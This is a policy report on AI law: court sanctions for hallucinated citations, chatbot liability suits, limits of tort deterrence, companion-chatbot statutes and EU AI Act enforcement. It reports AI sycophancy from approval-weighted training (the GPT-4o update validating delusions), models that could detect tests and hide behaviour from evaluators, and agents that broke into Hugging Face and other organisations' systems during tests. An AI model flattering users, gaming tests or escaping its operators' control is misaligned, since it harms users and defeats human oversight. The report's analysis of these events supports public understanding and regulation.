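Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He had found 712 by the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 he had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

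These counts can't show whether the rate fell, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many fakes went unnoticed. The count could rise even if each user had become more careful, because more lawyers use AI each year and judges and opponents now know to check. Growth in the count for American lawyers has slowed, from about fifteenfold in 2025 to a little over double in 2026 at the current pace. But three years of fines and bad publicity have not made the mistake rare.

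One reason is that many people who make this mistake never heard the warning. About 60% of the American cases involve people representing themselves. Many of them will go to court only once, so penalising one person does little to teach others. Lawyers have less excuse, although specialist tools can mislead them too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products.

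Penalties also vary widely. In American cases involving lawyers, the median monetary penalty is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) notes that similar errors can bring anything from a warning to a suspension. One of the harshest outcomes came in a New York trademark case, Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue. Fourteen of the 60 cases in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist, and he filed more false citations while the judge was asking him to explain the first ones. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client, and in October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs against the lawyer, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

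Judges and arbitrators have made the same mistake. As of May 2026, Charlotin's database includes a Georgia case in which he lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as having used AI. The state's supreme court threw out the judge's order. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

Fake citations should have been an easy problem for courts. Courts already had the power to punish false filings, anyone with a legal database can check a citation in minutes, and whoever signs a filing is responsible for it. Some courts have responded well. One now requires filers to verify their authorities, and several judges have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the error quickly. Airlines also rely on people being willing to admit errors. Even so, courts have mostly learned to deal with fake citations after they are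 filed.

### Who answers for a chatbot

In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which hears small claims, decided Moffatt v. Air Canada. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested in its defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

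The tribunal rejected this, held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It was also an easy case, since Air Canada had chosen to offer the chatbot to its customers and Moffatt could show exactly what the wrong answer cost him.

Garcia v. Character Technologies raised the harder question of whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after heavy use of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to role-playing chatbots. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Under American law, the maker of a defective product can be strictly liable, meaning it has to pay for the harm even if it took reasonable care. That rule generally doesn't cover ideas and expression, and Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech.

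In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that the design claims covered defaults, reinforcement loops and missing safeguards. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Google and the founders had to stay in the case, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents families in these lawsuits.

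Conway decided only whether Garcia's claims could succeed if her account of the facts was true. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, as Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* reports, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the death. Other courts can follow Conway's reasoning, but they don't have to.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They alleged that ChatGPT had validated Adam's most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied the allegations and argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, according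 to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

Other families and users also sued. In January 2026, a judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Of the first eight, two concerned minors, and in four the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of breaking California's law against aiding suicide, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In August, a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

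Later plaintiffs have used OpenAI's documents to argue that a safer design was possible. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her medication, after which she died. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a limit users can't override but give its medical guidance less force. Her parents argue that OpenAI could have made its medical guidance equally binding. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says the model involved, GPT-4o, is no longer available.

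State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states in October, mainly accusing the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states are reusing arguments from their recently settled cases against Meta over teenagers and social media. Oregon sued in November and claimed losses of at least $2.035 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

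The October suits also go beyond harm to users. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In a small example of transfer, lawyers who had learned to sue over addictive apps applied the same consumer-protection laws to AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. No court has yet ruled on whether those laws cover such cases.

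### The case for liability as a deterrent

If liability can make companies careful about chatbots, it might also make them careful about far larger risks. The basic economic argument is that a company will take too many risks if it keeps the profits while strangers bear the losses. If it has to pay for the losses, it has a reason to spend money on safety whenever that costs less than the harm it prevents. Regulators don't have to know which precautions are best, because the company has an incentive to find them and knows the most about its own systems.

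Strict liability strengthens that incentive, since a company can't avoid paying damages by showing that it followed the industry's usual practice, which may be poor. Insurance can add pressure before an accident happens, because an insurer that expects to cover the damage will charge more for dangerous practices and may insist on inspections.

Lawsuits seem to get OpenAI's attention. On the day the Raines sued, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. But the case was also front-page news, and bad publicity may have mattered as much as the threat of damages. Hallucinated citations in court filings suggest that penalties do little to deter people who don't expect to make the mistake. Large AI companies will probably respond better to penalties than individual litigants do, because they have legal departments and expect to be sued again.

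### Why it weakens as the harm grows

No company can pay out more than it has. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a firm worth $1 trillion is about to release a system with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

1% × $50 trillion = $500 billion

but if the worst happens, the firm can lose only its $1 trillion, so it expects to pay at most

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

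or 2% of the expected harm. Now suppose a precaution that would remove the risk entirely costs $20 billion. Society would gain 25 times what it spent, but a firm that cared only about its liability would save money by doing without. For a 1% chance of a $100 million accident, the same firm would expect to pay the full $1 million. Liability therefore works well for ordinary accidents and loses most of its force for the ones that matter most here.

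Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would have courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a smaller accident reveals that a company took an uninsurable risk. Suppose a company's carelessness has a one in 100,000 chance of causing the $50 trillion harm, which makes the expected harm $500 million, and a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first. If a court would add $5 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the company can expect to pay $500 million on average, which equals the expected harm.

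This is the most promising answer, partly because it makes companies pay for near misses, which other organisations have often ignored. But it works only for fairly small risks. In the first illustration, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the court would have to add $5 trillion, five times what the firm is worth. Punitive damages also usually require proof of serious misconduct, and the US Supreme Court has said they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, but insurers can cover only so much. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held less than $1 trillion in capital worldwide in 2025.

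Legislators have already faced this problem with nuclear power. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required American reactor operators to carry insurance, and later amendments added a shared fund that all of them would pay into after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit of operators' liability. Governments can therefore make an industry insure itself against disasters, but preventing them depends in large part on inspections and licensing.

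Private lawsuits may also come too late to prevent a catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic, because plaintiffs normally need an injury before suing. State governments can often sue over misleading safety claims before anyone is injured. Courts can issue orders to prevent harm, but they need evidence of a specific danger.

Proving the cause would probably be harder, too. The families suing OpenAI have an unusual advantage because they have their relatives' chat records, but the company still disputes that ChatGPT caused the deaths. After a biological attack, investigators would have to trace the disease to a person, who might be dead, and then show which of several AI models, papers and websites had made the attack possible. If the attacker used a model that anyone can download, there might be no chat records.

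### What experience in court builds

Court cases mainly build legal authority. Before Garcia, it was uncertain whether anyone could sue over a chatbot's design as they could over a faulty car's, and now at least one reasoned decision holds that they can. The principle isn't limited to teenagers or suicide, so a company whose agent damages a hospital's computers could face the same claim if a court accepts that the agent is a product. The legal scholar writing in Homeland Security Newswire wants the law to go further in this direction, with duties that protect interests such as safety and privacy across technologies. States have instead begun passing statutes specific to companion chatbots, while senators have held a hearing on developer liability.

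Lawsuits also reveal information that others can learn from, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. However, settlements cut this process short, and what the parties learn may stay confidential. Courts consider only the cases brought to them, and although judges and lawyers are gaining some expertise in how chatbots work, little of it concerns weapons or ways to shut down a runaway system.

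Lawsuits are usually slow, but judges can move quickly when the request is narrow and the danger is clear. In April 2026, a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her former partner off ChatGPT because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Her lawyer said the judge acted in less than one business day, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI also had to hand over the chat logs within days. Such an order works only if the company can comply, so it would be useless against an AI system that had copied itself beyond the company's reach.

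Lawsuits over shootings may produce the court decisions most relevant to catastrophic misuse. Victims and families are suing OpenAI over a 2025 attack at Florida State University and a 2026 attack at a school in British Columbia, and they say the killers planned both with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI has asked the Florida court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it is not liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In the Canadian cases, the company argues that it does not share psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If judges decide that it does, the same reasoning could require an AI company to report a user who seems to be planning to release a pathogen.

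## Rules for companion chatbots and flattering models

Courts usually judge a chatbot after it has harmed someone, but legislators can set limits in advance. Since 2025, several have set limits on companion chatbots, which companies design, or people use, for ongoing emotional or social relationships. Rules that protect children from a technology mostly control who may use it, but these also control what the model does, such as whether it may claim to have feelings or flatter a teenager. They are among the first laws to regulate a model's behaviour, which governments would also have to regulate if a much more capable model became dangerous.

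### Why training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Ordinary training can produce it even if no developer wants it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. Developers further train a text-predicting model on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

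People often like being agreed with, and they click a thumbs-up button long before they find out whether the advice was any good. The result depends on how much weight approval gets. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can either criticise it honestly or flatter him. With invented scores from 0 to 1, the honest answer gets 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while the flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.95. If approval makes up 30% of the total, the scores are

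honest: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71

and training favours honesty. If approval makes up half, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one about 0.78, so training favours flattery. The switch happens at 40%. A developer who adjusts the weights slightly can cross that line without noticing, since each signal still looks sensible by itself.

### The GPT-4o update

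Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

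OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mostly tested for harm by malicious users, and the users at risk from this update were not malicious. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new model and liked it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

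The training and the A/B test both failed because they treated users' approval as a sign of quality. A check that relies on the same measure as the training can't reveal a flaw in that measure. This matters beyond flattery because a model could also learn to satisfy a safety test without being safe.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Few institutions in this report have responded to an AI problem within days. But the flaw was visible in millions of conversations, and OpenAI controlled every copy of the model. A flaw would not be so visible in a model that concealed its behaviour, and no company would control every copy of a model that anyone could download.

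OpenAI made a more lasting change to how it decides on releases. Previously, it used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch. It then promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user metrics looked good. Simon Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, compared the document to a good service outage report, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

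That promise is the part of the episode that most clearly carries over to catastrophic risks, because deception is among the behaviours that matter most in a very capable model. But it is voluntary, and outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has kept it. The company did delay its newest model over safety concerns in autumn 2026, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). By then its agents had attacked another company, which was probably a bigger reason for the delay than flattery.

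### From reminders to limits on behaviour

The early companion laws mostly require notices. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must suggest a break every three hours and take steps against sexual content. New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025 and requires a similar suicide protocol and reminders that the user isn't talking to a human, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*.

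In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaced California's rules for minors. Legislators called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents had sued OpenAI. In October 2026, New York enacted a law that bans specific chatbot behaviours.

| Law | Main duties begin | Limits on flattery | Testing and audits | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | November 2025 | None | None | No regular reports |
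| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | None | None | Yearly count of crisis referrals from July 2027 |
| New York's second law | January 2027 | Bans "flattery or sycophancy" toward minors | None | Complaints from the public |
| Adam's Law | July 2027 | Measures against excessive praise of children | Risk assessment before release; independent audits from 2029 | Audit summaries and complaints |

California would have learned little about model behaviour from SB 243, because a rise in crisis referrals could mean either that more users are in distress or that the company has got better at spotting distress. Legislators also rewrote the rules for minors eight months after they took effect and well before the first report was due. As with New York's school policies, the change seems to have come more from public concern than from evidence that the old rules had failed.

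Adam's Law requires much more. Before a company releases a new or substantially changed chatbot that children can use, it must assess the risks of physical, financial and severe psychological harm, privacy intrusions and discrimination, and reduce those it finds. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, not by how the company markets it, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections.

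According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot, when talking to children, from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support or praising them out of proportion to the context. By default, a child can use the chatbot for at most two hours a day. If a company knows that a child died or was seriously hurt after conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the records for at least three years.

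New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" chatbot features that companies may not offer to minors. For example, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, present anything as its personal opinion, or use what the minor said about their health more than 12 hours earlier. The attorney general can add features that simulate companionship to the list, and can ask a court for penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law applies to almost any conversational AI, with exceptions for uses such as customer service.

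New York's law doesn't define flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). A tutoring chatbot that tells a pupil "well done" after a hard problem could arguably break the law. To enforce the ban, the attorney general will need some way to distinguish encouragement from sycophancy. Developing a way to do this would be useful practice, but the law doesn't require companies to run tests that could help.

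In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of American states and territories wrote to OpenAI and 12 other companies about sycophantic and delusional answers. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and a process for reporting psychological harms similar to the one for data breaches. The letters were not binding, but their requests were closer to what a regulator of frontier AI would want than anything in SB 243.

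In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots and children. It covered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*. The FTC asked the companies how they tested for harm before and after release, using a power to demand information without first accusing a company of breaking the law. Unlike a lawsuit against one company, the inquiry gives officials internal information from several developers at once. A lawyer for Megan Garcia's firm later requested the FTC's internal analyses, presumably for use in other cases.

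China's rules on human-like chatbots also cover adults. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 that would have required companies to watch for emotional dependence and to have a person take over when a user spoke of suicide. Large services would also have had to submit security assessments. The final rules took effect in July 2026. The American laws don't protect adults from flattery unless a company chooses to extend the children's rules to everyone, even though the GPT-4o update affected users of all ages.

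### The argument over child safety

Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argues that rules like these could prepare regulators for larger risks. According to the article, child-safety campaigners and people worried about catastrophe want some of the same things, particularly transparency and testing. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compared AI products to car seats, which manufacturers have to test before parents can use them. He argued that if testers routinely asked what harm a product could do, the benefits would go beyond children.

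The argument is plausible because regulating the two kinds of harm involves similar tasks. An official who requires a test for sycophancy has to decide which test is good enough, who may run it and what happens when a model fails. Officials face the same decisions when a model might help someone build a weapon. Investigators who study preserved chat records learn to work out what a model did and why, and companies that are audited get used to letting outsiders in.

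In the article, Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, preferred regulating the process of building a product to regulating particular harms, because rules about the process can also cover risks nobody has thought of yet. Adam's Law does both. Its ban on simulated romance would not help against a cyberattack, but its demand for a risk assessment before release could work for almost any hazard if legislators changed the list of harms.

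Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was more cautious. He welcomed the attention to children but worried about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would prefer federal rules that require frontier companies to be open about their safety practices and to have auditors check that those practices work. Risks to children would be one part of those rules.

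His concern has proved reasonable so far. State legislatures passed more than two dozen child-safety bills on social media and AI in 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. California and New York now define the covered chatbots differently and set different limits on flattery. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly came closer to what Brundage wanted, because it defined both child-safety incidents and harm from frontier models and applied both to the same developers.

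In *AI & Child Safety*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in autumn 2025 that narrow fixes would fail to achieve even their own aims. Children lie about their age, borrow adult accounts or move to less careful services. When Britain introduced online age checks, downloads of software that disguises a user's location rose sharply. Leicht also thought narrow rules would help companies deflect blame, since a company that complied could say its safeguards worked and the child or the parents were at fault.

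He accepted that child safety was a rare chance to pass good AI laws. But he feared legislators would use it up on age gates and neglect the larger question of how to regulate persuasive systems that people increasingly depend on. He wanted lawmakers to set safety goals and license private organisations to enforce them, because rules written for today's chatbots could soon be out of date. He also warned about "shallow metrics", targets that a developer can train a model to meet without making it safer.

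Leicht and the Transformer article do not respond to each other, but in both accounts child safety could lead to broader rules. They differ on whether narrow laws are a step towards those rules or a substitute for them. Later events partly support each view. OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law and now places users it estimates to be under 18 in a separate product, ChatGPT for Teens, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. This is much the kind of fix that Leicht predicted companies would favour. But Adam's Law also includes risk assessments and audits, which go well beyond an age gate, and the draft regulations that will guide its age checks do not accept users' own statements of their age.

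### What could be used on a frontier model

Sycophancy shares a cause with some of the failures that worry researchers most: training rewards a model for whatever its evaluators approve of, and the model learns to win approval in ways they didn't intend. Tests for sycophancy could therefore be a good first step toward testing for those failures. For example, a tester can ask the same factual question twice, once as a user who believes the answer is yes and once as a user who believes it is no. If the model agrees both times, it is sycophantic.

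This test works because the model doesn't change its behaviour to pass. A model that detected the test could give the same correct answer both times, then go back to flattering ordinary users. An inspector who had spent years checking chatbots for flattery would know how to design careful comparisons but would have little practice with a system that hid its behaviour from testers. Age checks, reminders and crisis referrals offer even less practice, because a company can add them without understanding why its model behaves as it does.

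The audits in Adam's Law are the most promising mechanism, but they will build less expertise in government than they might have. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) describes a report on whether the company has adopted and followed the required policies. An auditor could write much of that from documents, without investigating the model in depth. The California Legislature's *SB 1119* analyzes an earlier version, which called for annual audits and sent the full reports to the attorney general. The final law requires audits every two years and gives the attorney general a summary, with access to the full report only "for cause". Most of the technical knowledge will therefore stay with auditors and companies.

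The first of those audits aren't due until January 2029, more than three and a half years after the GPT-4o update. OpenAI noticed and reversed its mistake within a week, but the public system for catching similar mistakes will take years to build.

The laws also don't cover the AI systems that have caused the most alarm. New York exempts AI that a business uses internally, and California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots used only for internal research or productivity. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were running in OpenAI's own tests, not serving as companions. Neither state's companion law gives officials authority over how a company trains such a system or what it connects the system to.

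Some of the powers could still be useful. New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation before it happens, and to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Courts and officials would learn from the first such order, for example, how to verify that a company had deleted a model. But these powers cover only banned features for minors, so legislators would have to extend them before the attorney general could use them in a case involving an engineered pathogen or an escaped agent.

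The FTC's authority is broader because it covers unfair and deceptive practices in general. In April 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators that the agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator", according to Lima-Strong (2026) in *Transcript*. By October the FTC had confirmed a wider investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, while companies were disclosing that their systems had acted beyond users' instructions. The agency could issue formal demands for information, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

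Officials who had already questioned OpenAI about its chatbots should be better placed to question it about its agents, although the FTC has not said whether the same staff are involved. The chatbot inquiry gave the FTC experience with AI developers but no new authority, since its powers predate companion chatbots. Because its mandate is to protect consumers, it would have to show how an agent that broke into another company's computers had harmed or misled consumers.

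## Extending AI law from ordinary harms to the most capable models

The FTC has to stretch its consumer protection mandate to question OpenAI about its agents. Legislators can avoid that problem by writing rules specifically for the most capable models, and they have done so in two ways. The European Union started with a law about everyday uses of AI and later added a tier for models that could do harm on a very large scale. California, New York and Illinois wrote separate statutes aimed at catastrophic risks from the start. If dealing with ordinary harms is good preparation for larger ones, the European approach should have produced better or earlier rules.

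### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk and banned a few, such as social scoring by governments. Companies could sell software for "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan, if they tested and documented it and made sure a person could oversee it. Chatbots had to disclose that they were machines, and most other software faced no new duties. The Commission took much of this design from EU product safety law, which requires makers of lifts and toys to show that their products meet certain requirements before selling them.

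The design works when a product has a specific purpose. A model that can write poems, rank job applicants and explain chemistry has no obvious place in it, and the draft did not cover such models. Member states began discussing them in late 2021. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, they agreed on a position that would have extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI at a later date. Those duties were an awkward fit because a developer can't test a model in advance for every possible use.

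ChatGPT made the regulation of general-purpose models one of the main disputes in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. A legal commentary published by Cambridge, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, links the decision to cover these models to the rapid spread of generative AI. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to put duties on the models' developers, regardless of how customers used the models. That November, France, Germany and Italy, worried about their own AI companies, argued for codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions. In December 2023, after three days of talks, negotiators agreed that every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, and that developers of the most capable models would have to do much more.

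This is fairly good evidence for iterative deployment, since a public release helped get rules on the most dangerous models into law in about a year. But legislators were reacting more to how quickly ChatGPT spread and what later models might do than to anything they had learned from handling its harms. They also had to invent a new category because the existing ones didn't fit.

### The systemic-risk tier

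The new category is the general-purpose model with systemic risk, and a model belongs in it if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* gives a numerical shortcut. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A chip that performs a million billion of them per second (10^15) would need

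10^25 ÷ 10^15 = 10^10 seconds ≈ 317 years

to reach the threshold, but 10,000 such chips would need less than 12 days. In its European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, the Commission estimated that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros.

Computing power is easy to count and roughly indicates a model's ability, but it doesn't measure danger. A small model trained mostly on biology could be more useful to a weapon-maker than a large one trained to chat. The Commission can therefore add a model below the threshold to the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists, and it can also change the threshold. In the same questions and answers, it wrote that the set of models in the tier may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced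 models".

The second reason applies the practice argument to regulation, because a model that seems to need special supervision now may not need it once society has learned to live with it. This makes sense for misinformation, if readers and platforms do get better at spotting it. But it would be a mistake to relax the duties on a model that can help design a pathogen just because schools and banks have got used to it.

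artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists what developers of models in the tier have to do. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the Commission "without undue delay", and they must protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion. Systemic risk covers serious harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it is much broader than catastrophe.

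The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes these duties more specific. The Code is a voluntary way of complying with the law, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by other means. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who use the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. They estimate how likely and severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they reduce it and assess it again until it is.

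Only harmful manipulation is close to the problems that schools, courts and companion-chatbot laws have dealt with. The Code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

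### The first months of enforcement

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand information, get access to a model to test it and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission prefers to discuss problems informally with developers, in "technical compliance dialogues", before it uses any of these powers.

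A developer that breaks the rules can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the same fine for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The company has a right to respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One set, sent to developers of advanced models, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went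 to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data, which matters mainly to copyright holders.

In July, agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office thought them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November, the office also asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe.

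According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had been filing incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. This last problem limits any reporting law, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

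*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wants to know how the two companies have changed their safety practices since the summer, and whether newer models are harder to monitor. The Commission received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies. It had not found a breach or fined anyone.

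### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models before their release, which could decide these cases. The Act regulates products once a company places them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Several lawyers have concluded that the Act doesn't cover what happened in the laboratories' tests.

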